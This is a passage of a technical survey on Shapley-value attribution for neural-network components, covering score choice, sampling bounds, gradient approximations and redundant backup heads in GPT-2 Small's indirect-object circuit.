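A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. When a model chooses between one harmful and one harmless answer, the behaviour score could be the harmful answer's logit minus the harmless answer's, the probability of the harmful answer, or the rate at which the model gives it. If these are the only two possible answers, a logit difference of d gives the harmful answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A model that always picks the more likely answer gives the harmful one whenever d is above 0.

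In the next example, switching on head A always adds 3 to the logit difference and switching on head B always adds 2. The table compares two prompts. With both heads off, the logit difference is −4 on the first prompt and −2.5 on the second.

| Starting difference | Behaviour score | A's share | B's share | Dividend of {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | logit difference | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −4 | probability | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
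| −4 | harmful answer given (1 or 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2.5 | logit difference | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| −2.5 | probability | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| −2.5 | harmful answer given (1 or 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The heads do the same thing on both prompts, but their shares of the harmful answer are equal on the first prompt, while A gets the whole share on the second. The dividends are also misleading. The heads never influence each other, yet the probability score gives the pair a dividend of 0.36 on the first prompt, only because probability isn't a linear function of the logit difference. Before concluding that two components interact, an analyst should check whether the interaction still appears when the score is put on a different scale.

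Researchers who want to detect small effects usually prefer logit differences. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, used them because the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the examples, and shifts in probability are negligible in that range. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several scores and rejected probability for a similar reason. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because researchers who measure probability can miss components that work against the behaviour. Using matched pairs of prompts, they found both known heads of this kind in GPT-2 Small's circuit with the logit difference, but only one with probability.

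But a logit difference compares only two answers, and it can rise even when the ablated model is producing gibberish and both answers have become improbable. Many harmful replies are also whole paragraphs long, with no single token to measure. The natural score is then the rate of harmful replies, which is also what a developer wants to reduce. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this rate in *Mechanist* to score a model they had fine-tuned on safe-looking text written by an unsafe model. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions, up from 20.3% before fine-tuning.

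Sampled rates are noisy. With 100 sampled replies per coalition and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the Shapley axioms can fail when a model's outputs are random and each evaluation uses new samples. For example, a null player can get a nonzero share if two coalitions that should score the same produce different samples.

Whether a component looks useful or harmful can also depend on the score. Wang and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, a small language model, prompts that mentioned a person's false belief. Zeroing a few attention heads reduced the model's accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% but raised its accuracy on what the person believed to 100%.

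### Small coalitions and unfamiliar internal states

The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so ablating one head while leaving all the others on tests a case that carries only 1/144 of the weight in that head's Shapley value. Coalitions with fewer than half of the other heads carry exactly half of the weight, and the network was never trained to run with so many heads off.

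A combination of replacements can be unnatural even if each is ordinary on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) with internal states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that the same problem arises for most other shapes.

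Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on natural inputs. In a Shapley game, a pernicious departure would change the scores of some coalitions, and the formula would divide that change among the components as though the change helped explain the intact model.

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway, and measuring how unusual the altered state looks does not reliably detect this. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew when an intervention had used one. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance, because interventions that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those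 that didn't. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later neurons to their natural ranges and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons left those ranges, but not reliably when only their combination was unnatural.

Liu and Chen altered the state at one point in an otherwise intact network. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. With one method of intervention in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task. The low figures may not carry over to coalitions with most components off, which disturb the network much more.

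Analysts can compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers, as Li and Subramani did, because removing any large set of components does some damage. They can also break a Shapley value down by coalition size. If most of a head's value comes from coalitions with under a tenth of the heads on, the value is weak evidence of how the head affects the full model that people use.

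### A game without ablation

Never switching anything off avoids unfamiliar states, but it changes what the shares mean. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) ran intact models on 500 school maths problems and recorded which tokens each head attended to most. A coalition's score is the entropy of its heads' records, a measure of how unpredictable they are. A head's share therefore reflects how varied its attention is and how much it overlaps with that of other heads. Because the game uses no ablation and no behaviour score, the share doesn't reflect the head's effect on the model's answers.

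The calculation also mixes two sign conventions. If two heads always attend to the same token, and that token is equally likely to be either of two, each head's record has an entropy of 1 bit, and so do the two records together. The pair's dividend is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and each head's Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Bouchaffra's formula adds half of the overlap instead of subtracting it, so each head gets 3/2 and the total is 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 1 bit. An appendix derives a score with the opposite sign, which would make the overlap positive, but each head's own entropy would then count negatively.

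Some of Bouchaffra's results may reflect the sample size. Bouchaffra reports an overlap of about 6.215 for nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, an older language model, and interprets this as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of problems. The formula gives this value for any two heads whose records differ on every problem, whether or not the heads do similar work.

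The scores did have some use for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same number at random raised it to about 38. When Bouchaffra removed 12% of the heads or fewer, random pruning sometimes did better.

### Sampling orders

Exact Shapley values require 2ⁿ scores, which is about a million for 20 components and a billion for 30. For larger games, researchers usually sample orders:

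1. Draw an order of the n components at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Ablate all the components and record the score.
3. Switch the components on in that order. After each one, record the new score and credit the change to that component.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each component's credits.

The averages are unbiased, meaning that their expected values equal the true Shapley values. If the scores of the empty and full coalitions don't change between orders, the averages also add up exactly to v(N) − v(∅).

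Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of orders that is always enough. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be one component's credits in m independent orders, φ its true Shapley value and X̄ the average credit. All credits lie in a range of width R. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality and independence give

P(X̄ − φ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−smε) × (E[e^(s(X₁ − φ))])ᵐ.

By Hoeffding's lemma, the expectation on the right is at most e^(s²R²/8). The bound is then exp(−smε + ms²R²/8), which is smallest at s = 4ε/R², where it equals exp(−2mε²/R²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

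P(|X̄ − φ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/R²).

To keep this probability at or below δ, the analyst needs m ≥ R² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) orders. If the score is a probability or a rate, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so R = 2. Estimating one component's value to within 0.02 with 95% confidence then takes 4 × ln(40)/0.0008, or about 18,400 orders. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

This number depends on the score. If switching a component on never lowers the score, R is 1 and about 4,600 orders are enough. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the probability of one answer minus that of another, which lies between −1 and 1. Marginal contributions can then range from −2 to 2, and the bound rises to about 73,800 orders. A logit difference has no fixed limits, so the bound doesn't apply unless the analyst can establish limits.

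The same orders can be used to estimate every component's value, but the chance that at least one estimate is off by too much grows with the number of components. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the failure probability by the number of estimates. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, that raises the number of orders needed to about 43,300. Each order passes through 145 coalitions, so scoring every coalition on 1,000 prompts would take over 6 billion runs of the model.

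When the score is an average over prompts, the analyst can greatly reduce the number of runs by drawing a new random prompt for each order and running only that prompt. The credits still lie between −1 and 1 and still average to the Shapley values, so the bound holds with about 6.3 million runs. For the same reason, one sampled reply per coalition is enough when the score is a rate of harmful replies.

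Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so fewer orders are often enough. In the three-component example, A's credit is 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.37. By the normal approximation, about 1,300 orders are then enough for an error of 0.02. But an analyst who stops early because the credits hardly vary can miss a component that has an effect in only a few orders. A head that adds 1 in one order out of 1,000 will probably show no effect in the first 500.

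Pairing each order with its reverse also reduces estimation error. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) uses this method for neurons. The dividend of a pair of components goes to whichever comes later in the order, so averaging an order with its reverse gives each component half. If all sets of three or more components have zero dividends, one order and its reverse are therefore enough to give the exact Shapley values. Nonzero dividends for larger sets still cause errors, because the members between the first and last in the set get nothing from either order.

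Other methods score separate coalitions instead of following orderings of the components. The best known, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum of the components to the sampled scores and uses the fitted weights as the shares. *Shapley Values* (2025) derives the error of this estimate for large samples and checks the result on a four-player game. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) avoids scoring the same coalition twice and estimates the error by resampling the scores. Its method performed about as well as an established package. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) cites two other methods, PolySHAP and Proxy-SPEX, which model interactions to reduce the number of scores needed.

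### Truncation and bandit sampling

Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation needed to estimate Shapley values for large image classifiers in two ways. The first, truncation, removes components from the intact model in a random order. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm treats the model as no longer working and gives every remaining component in that order a credit of 0. This made the calculation almost ten times faster.

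Truncation stops removing components once the score is low, which works when a low score means that the model is broken. But a low harm score often means that the model is working well. Suppose a refusal component prevents a harmful answer, so the intact model scores 0 and removing the component raises the score to 1. Truncation would stop before removing anything and credit every component with 0. It would be safer to stop when accuracy on ordinary questions collapses, though the ablated model could still produce harmful text after that point.

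Ghorbani and Zou's second method takes its name from the multi-armed bandit, a gambler's problem of choosing which slot machines to keep playing. The aim is to find the k components with the largest Shapley values:

1. Keep a running average and a confidence interval for each component.
2. Sample more orders only for components whose interval, less a small tolerance, still contains the k-th largest average.
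3. Stop when there are none left.

On SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed about 100,000 samples per filter. The combined algorithm, with k = 100, needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and its ranking of the filters had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from plain sampling. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) reuses the method to find important neurons in networks that learn one task after another.

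The search takes less computation because it leaves most of the other components with rough estimates, so the shares may no longer add up to the total. It also finds only large positive values. A safety analyst would need a second search for the most negative ones, since components that suppress harm are just as important to know about.

### Integrated gradients

Gradient methods are much cheaper because they score all components at once. They turn each component's switch into a dial. If a is a component's normal output and a′ its replacement, setting the dial to t makes the component output a′ + t(a − a′). Imagine cutting every component into very many tiny pieces and switching the pieces on in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction t of each component would be on. The Shapley values of this limiting game are called Aumann–Shapley values, and component i's value is

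(aᵢ − a′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂aᵢ) dt,

where f is the behaviour score and all dials are at t when the gradient is taken. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) gives the same formula for input features, where it goes by the name of integrated gradients. The values add up to the difference between the scores with all dials at 1 and at 0.

Suppose the formula v = AC + BC − ABC also holds for dials between 0 and 1. With every dial at t, the gradient for A is t − t², which integrates to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 as t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for C is 2t − t², which integrates to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. These are the ordinary Shapley values. A real network may behave differently between the endpoints. For example, AB and AB² agree whenever each component is fully on or off, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both. But for AB², integrated gradients give 1/3 to A and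 2/3 to B, which violates equal treatment in the coalition game.

In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few values of t. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the sum of the shares then differs from the total by exactly the numerical integration error. In the three-component example, five steps that start at t = 0 give shares adding up to 0.88, and taking the midpoint of each step gives 1.01. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints in its study of refusal, since they are more accurate without extra computation. On a set of small photographs, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured average errors of 25–45%.

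A related method, edge attribution patching, scores the connections between components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, defines a connection's score as the change in the sending component's output times the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to the receiving component's input. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on a path.

Neither method gives Shapley values. In *MIB*'s formula for EAP-IG, the path changes only one component's output. Exact integration would therefore give the effect of ablating that component alone, so A and B in the three-component example would again get 0. Li and Subramani use a path between the starting vectors of two prompts, and all components can change along it. But they multiply each component's average gradient by that component's total change. In a chain where B copies A and the score copies B, both components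 get 1, so their values sum to 2 although the total effect is 1.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of gradient method. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which modifies how the gradient passes back through the network. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had a rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

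Gradients also need a smooth score, so they can't be applied directly to a rate of harmful replies. They are more useful for narrowing down the candidates. An analyst could pick the 12 highest-scoring components and then score all 4,096 of their coalitions by ablation. A screen that approximates single ablation would discard A and B before any coalitions were scored. Turning all the dials together is better because it gives A and B 1/6 each.

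## Redundancy, backup components and interactions

Shapley values can be the same for two redundant components as for two components that are both needed. Consider two games with components A and B. In the first, the behaviour appears if at least one of A and B is on. In the second, it appears only if both are on. Each component gets 1/2 in both games, but switching off A alone changes nothing in the first game and ends the behaviour in the second.

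With two components, A's Shapley value is the average of two numbers:

½[v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A, B}) − v({B})].

The first bracket is what A adds when B is off. The second is what the intact model loses when only A is ablated.

| Game | A adds alone | Intact model loses without A | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| either-or | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both needed | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| independent halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

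In the game of independent halves, each component adds 1/2 whether or not the other is present. This is the only one of the three games in which removing A lowers the score by A's share. An engineer who used that share to predict the effect of ablating A would expect the behaviour to halve in all three games, and would be wrong in the other two.

Reporting both numbers next to the share is enough to tell these games apart, but it may not be enough for larger ones. In the three-component example, A makes a difference only when added to the coalition {C}, so both of its numbers are 0, just as they would be for a component that never does anything.

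### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming an indirect object contains a well-documented case of redundancy. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Eight more heads can take over when the name movers fail, a kind of compensation called self-repair.

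*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how far the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one, which is 2.57 in the intact model. It set attention heads to zero, first one at a time and then together.

| Heads switched off | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when off together |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

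These figures give the Shapley values for a game with two players, the name movers as one group and the backups as the other, while the rest of the model stays on. The name movers add 0.28 when the backups are on and 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 when they are off, so their value is the average, 0.64. The backups add 0.30 when the name movers are on and 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02 when they are off, so their value is 0.66. The two groups therefore matter about equally, which single ablation also suggests, but each value is more than twice the fall in the margin from removing that group alone. The game doesn't divide the margin of 1.27 that remains with all eleven heads off.

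The study also measured each group's direct contribution in favour of the right name. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the remaining 133 heads −0.77. With the name movers off, the backups' contribution rises to 1.68 and that of the remaining heads to 0.39. These 133 heads, which include other members of the known circuit, therefore compensate for about as much of the loss as the backups do.

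Self-repair is also gradual. As the researchers turned down the name movers' outputs in steps, the average effect of removing one backup rose steadily, from 0.05 with the name movers at full strength to 0.08 at half strength and 0.10 with them off. To check that this response matters, they switched off the name movers and held the backups at their outputs in the intact model, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

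### Finding backups by ablating twice

Trying every combination of heads would find all such backups, but it takes too many runs. Conditional co-ablation needs only two ablations per candidate:

1. Choose a primary set S, such as the name movers.
2. Switch off one candidate head u in the intact model and record how the logits change.
3. Switch off S, then switch off u as well, and record the further change.
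4. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3.

A backup should get a high score because its effect grows when S is off. The method measures the size of a change by

Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)², summed over all tokens i,

where xᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, and x̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The analyst doesn't have to choose a behaviour score, but the result doesn't show whether the head helps or hurts the behaviour under study.

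*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measuring each component separately in the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. Let q be 1 when S is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose that a backup b and an irrelevant component n both output 1, and that the model adds

[q + (1 − q)b] × w

to its logits, where w is a fixed pattern. With S on, the bracket is 1 whatever b does. The backup and the irrelevant component then have the same output, the same gradient of zero and the same single ablation of zero, so no score based on these three facts can tell them apart. With S off, the bracket equals b, and removing b removes the whole pattern. The bracket is the either-or game in another notation, so the Shapley value also distinguishes the two, with 1/2 for b and 0 for n.

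A second theorem identifies what the comparison picks up. For an ordinary behaviour score, it is easiest to state with dividends. Switching off u removes the dividends of all sets that contain u. If S is already off, some of those dividends have already gone, namely those of sets that also contain a member of S. Therefore

effect of u with S off − effect of u with S on = −Σ d(T),

summed over all sets T that contain u and at least one member of S. In the either-or game the pair's dividend is −1, so the effect of B rises by 1 when A goes off. In the both-needed game the dividend is 1 and the effect falls by 1. One comparison thus covers interactions of every size, but only as a total. A head that backs up one member of S and depends on another may show no change.

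On GPT-2 Small, the method ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best standard attribution method tested on the intact model scored 0.665, and single ablation scored 0.603. Measuring effects only with the name movers off gave 0.758. Much of the method's accuracy comes from subtracting the effects in one state from those in the other, since a gradient method that made the same comparison scored 0.938.

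Two rankings that need no ablation also did well. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracked the name movers' scored 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96. But when removed along with the name movers, the first ranking's top eight heads reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than co-ablation's top eight did. The second ranking works only if the analyst already knows what name movers do.

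The choice of S also matters. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 most like the name movers in depth and in how much damage removing them did. Using these sets as S instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40. Even with the name movers as S, only four of the top eight heads in the ranking were documented backups, though some of the others may be undocumented backups.

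Evidence from other circuits is weaker. For these, the researchers measured repair by freezing each head at its normal output after removing the primary set. The method's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, they removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, plus ten more selected by the method being tested. With the original method's ten, performance fell 6.7 times as much on average as with ten random heads. But the figure was 6.9 for a gradient method that used only the intact model, and a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, accounts for much of both averages.

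The method also takes S as given, which is a problem for an analyst who doesn't yet know the circuit. In the three-component example, starting from S = {A} would reveal B, whose effect rises from 0 to 1. But an analyst who began with single ablation would find only C, and with S = {C} the effects of A and B stay at 0, so the search would miss both.

### Interactions inside a single ablation

Besides giving a head the output it would have on a second prompt, researchers can do the reverse, which is to run the second prompt and restore the head's original output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that these two experiments measure different things:

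effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction.

The interaction is how much more the head contributes when the rest of the model is also processing the original prompt. If Y is the output score, it equals

Y(both original) − Y(only the head original) − Y(only the rest original) + Y(neither original).

Here "the rest" means the signals that reach later layers without passing through the head. The four scores define a game with two players, the head and the rest, so the average of the two effects is the head's Shapley value in that game.

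Restoring the output of head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name movers, raises the score by 2.575, while removing it lowers the score by only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281 and the Shapley value is 1.43. Head 9.9 ranks first among the model's 144 heads by the effect of restoring and twelfth by the effect of removing.

Other heads show the opposite pattern. Several early heads detect that a name has occurred before, and later heads use this to steer the name movers away from it. In these experiments the second prompt contained three different names. Restoring one early head did almost nothing, because the heads it works with were still processing a prompt with no repeated name. All nine early heads ranked among the top 26 by the effect of removing them, but only one did by the effect of restoring them. An analyst who only removes heads will therefore tend to miss those that have substitutes,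 and one who only restores heads will tend to miss those that need partners.

The size of the interaction depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the model. Let δ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts and ε the change in the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

interaction = δᵀHε,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, averaged over the states between the four runs. It is zero if later layers respond linearly in that range, and it shrinks if either change is small. When the second prompt only swapped the two names, ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by removing and by restoring gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With three different names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15. An analyst who finds no interaction between two nearly identical prompts has therefore learned little about how the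 heads interact on prompts that differ more.

For all 36 pairs of an early head and a later head that uses its signal, removing both had less effect than the sum of the separate removals, as in the both-needed game. The documented backup heads varied more. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect whether the name movers were on or off, so by this test they aren't backups. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were turned off. Head 11.2 lowered the score by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers. These experiments replaced the removed heads' outputs with outputs from another prompt, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* replaced them with zeros, which may account for some of the difference between the two studies.

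Effects that change sign can also make a Shapley value misleadingly small. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 with the circuit on and raised it by 1.08 with the circuit off. In a game with these two groups as players, the circuit gets a Shapley value of 3.50 and the other heads get 0.18. The other heads' value is small because their two effects nearly cancel, although they have a large effect in both states.

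### The smallest and largest contribution

Instead of averaging a component's marginal contributions, an analyst can report their range. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* does this for the ten GPT-2 Small heads whose 1,024 coalitions it scored. For each head it takes the smallest contribution to any coalition, the largest, and the contribution when the head is the only one of the ten that is on. It then defines three parts:

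- The unique part is the smallest contribution.
- The redundant part is the contribution alone minus the smallest.
- The synergistic part is the largest contribution minus the contribution alone.

The three parts add up to the largest contribution. They distinguish the two games introduced at the start of this section, but not the roles in the three-component example.

| Game and component | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
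|---|---|---|---|
| either-or, A or B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both needed, A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| three components, A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| three components, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B can replace each other in the three-component example, but their redundant parts are 0. This is because the definition counts redundancy only in components that contribute alone, and A and B have no effect until C is on. The Shapley values at least differ between A (1/6) and C (2/3).

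Two of the name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, have very different profiles in GPT-2 Small. The score is again the margin for the right name.

| Head | Contribution alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.191 |
| 10.0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | 0.783 |

Head 10.0 lowers the margin when it is on without the other nine, but raises it by 0.783 in the best coalition, which an analyst who tested it only alone would miss. Head 9.6 is harder to interpret. Its contribution falls far below 0, whereas an ordinary substitute's contribution falls to about 0 when the component it duplicates is on. Most of 9.6's redundant part comes from a coalition in which it lowers the margin. The paper interprets the negative number as a sign of a backup head, although its own table lists 9.6 as a name mover.

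The profile also depends on which heads are included in the game. When the researchers extended the analysis to 26 heads, the redundant part of head 9.6 dropped to 0.763 and its synergistic part rose to 0.644. Each part relies on one or two extreme coalitions, which makes it sensitive to noise. If every score is accurate to within 0.01, the unique part can still be off by 0.02 and the other two parts by 0.04. Because each head can join 512 coalitions, the smallest of its noisy contributions will also tend to be too low.

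Applying the same idea to pairs works better on the three-component example. The interaction of i and j in a coalition T that contains neither is

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The paper defines a pair's synergy as the largest value of Δ over all coalitions T, or 0 if Δ is never positive. Its redundancy is the largest value of −Δ over the same coalitions, or 0 if Δ is never negative. A and B have a redundancy of 1 and no synergy, while A and C have a synergy of 1 and no redundancy.

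Among the ten heads, the clearest redundancy was between 3.0 and 5.5, which both help to detect the repeated name. Their redundancy was 0.226, and they had no synergy. Pairs of name movers averaged more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), which doesn't match the paper's description of heads with the same role as mainly redundant. Redundancy between name movers was slightly larger than synergy only with 26 heads.

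### MinShap

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses only the smallest marginal contribution. The paper is mainly about choosing input variables for a statistical model, where a variable can have a positive Shapley value even though the others already contain all its information. In one example, X₁ influences X₂, which influences X₃, which influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, but X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so using them correctly selects only X₃.

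MinShap scores a variable by its smallest contribution to any set of the other variables. If no contribution is negative, this score is 0 for exactly those variables that are redundant given all the rest, but only under an assumption called null monotonicity: if adding a variable to a set S changes nothing, adding it to any larger set that contains S also changes nothing. If a variable's smallest contribution is 0, it adds nothing to some set, so by null monotonicity it also adds nothing to the set of all the others. Conversely, if it adds nothing to the set of all the others and never makes a negative contribution, its smallest contribution is 0.

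A component is redundant given all the others when ablating it alone has an effect of 0. So where the assumption holds, MinShap identifies the same components as ablating each one separately in the intact model, but single ablation takes far fewer runs. Like single ablation, MinShap misses components that can replace each other, and gives 0 to both A and B in the either-or game.

Where the assumption fails, a MinShap value of 0 means even less. In the both-needed game, A adds nothing alone but adds 1 when B is on. MinShap gives both components 0, although removing either one ends the behaviour. It also gives 0 to C in the three-component example. Zheng and Raskutti suggest using the method on attention heads and circuits if these work fairly independently. They warn that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions or changes in how the network works under ablation could violate the assumption.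 Redundancy alone does not necessarily violate it, since the either-or game satisfies it. The assumption fails whenever a component can contribute only when another is on, which is common in a network where later layers process what earlier ones write.

A positive minimum is more informative, because it means the component adds something to every coalition. MinShap's minimum is the same quantity as the unique part in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, where it was positive for six of the ten heads. None of the six was a name mover, even though the name movers write the answer. This is likely because a name mover can copy the wrong name when the heads that steer it are off.

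### Interaction indices

Shapley values can also be extended from single components to pairs. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens described in 1999, is a weighted average of a pair's interaction Δ(T) over all coalitions of the other components:

Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δ(T), summed over all coalitions T without i and j.

The weight on each set T is the probability that T is the set of components before i and j in a random order where i and j join together as one player. In terms of dividends, the index for a pair is the sum of d(S)/(|S| − 1) over all sets S that contain both members. A negative index means that the two components mostly replace each other, and a positive index means that they mostly reinforce each other.

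The Shapley–Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2020, reports values for sets of components up to a size k that the analyst chooses. It gives each set of size k or smaller its own dividend, and splits the dividend of any larger set equally among its subsets of size k. The reported values add up to the total effect. With k = 1, they are the ordinary Shapley values.

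With k = 2, both indices give the pair −1 in the either-or game and 1 in the both-needed game, so they show a difference between the games that the Shapley values do not show. The two indices differ from each other once a third component is involved.

| Pair | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley–Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, three-component example | −1/2 | −1/3 | 0 |
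| A and C, three-component example | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| any two inputs, three-way XOR with output 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |

The negative values for A and B correctly show that they can replace each other. With k = 3, the pair gets 0 and the redundancy appears only in the value for all three components, which is −1. An analyst who calculated the index with k = 3 but reported only the pair values would not show that B can take over from A.

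The last row comes from a theorem in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. Three-way XOR is a function of three inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If a coin flip replaces any missing input, the expected output is 1/2 unless all three inputs are present. So apart from the constant, the only nonzero dividend is the one for all three inputs together. It is 1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when the output is 0. According to the theorem, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4, while indices such as Shapley–Taylor give each pair 0. The paper's own method, applied to the squared prediction error, gives each input a synergistic part of 1/2 and no other part.

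The paper concludes that a single number per pair can't represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. But it also states that the theorem is an exact result about three-way XOR, not a general impossibility result. It predicts the same problem in systems where every interaction involves at least three inputs. The proof also depends on the choice of k. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair zero when k = 3, but it then assigns the missing 1/2 or −1/2 to the three inputs as a set. That is more informative than the paper's own profile, which shows that each input needs others but not which ones.

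The theorem is therefore a good reason to check what pairs leave out before stopping at them. One way is to add up the dividends of all single components and pairs and compare the sum with the total effect. In the three-component example the sum is twice the total effect, and in three-way XOR it is 0, so the whole effect is missing. A matching sum is less conclusive than a mismatch, because positive and negative dividends of larger sets can cancel. The check also needs few runs by the standards of this field. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, it takes the scores of 10,296 pairs, 144 single heads, the empty coalition and the intact model.

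## Studies that computed Shapley values for network components

Shapley values reached neural networks through lesion analysis, which infers the function of a brain region from the abilities lost when injury destroys it. Like a single ablation, a single lesion can mislead because another region may take over. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis to address this problem. Researchers damage many combinations of elements, measure the system's performance after each, and compute Shapley values from the results. Kaufman and colleagues point out that such a set of experiments is already a coalitional game.

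*Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (2008) notes that researchers studying biological systems can hardly ever run all 2ⁿ experiments needed to test every combination of n elements, so the method has to work from a small part of them. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016) divides the brain into 16 regions and treats the regions that a stroke spared as the coalition, so researchers can't choose which coalitions to measure and have only those that strokes happened to leave. In a trained network, an analyst can ablate any combination of components and repeat the experiment at will. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this with all the neurons and all the connections of their small game-playing network.

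### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou extended the method to large image classifiers in 2020. In their main experiment, they computed Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, without changing any weights, and scored each coalition of intact filters by the network's accuracy on a random batch of 128 photographs. They computed the values on half of a set of 50,000 images and tested them on the other half.

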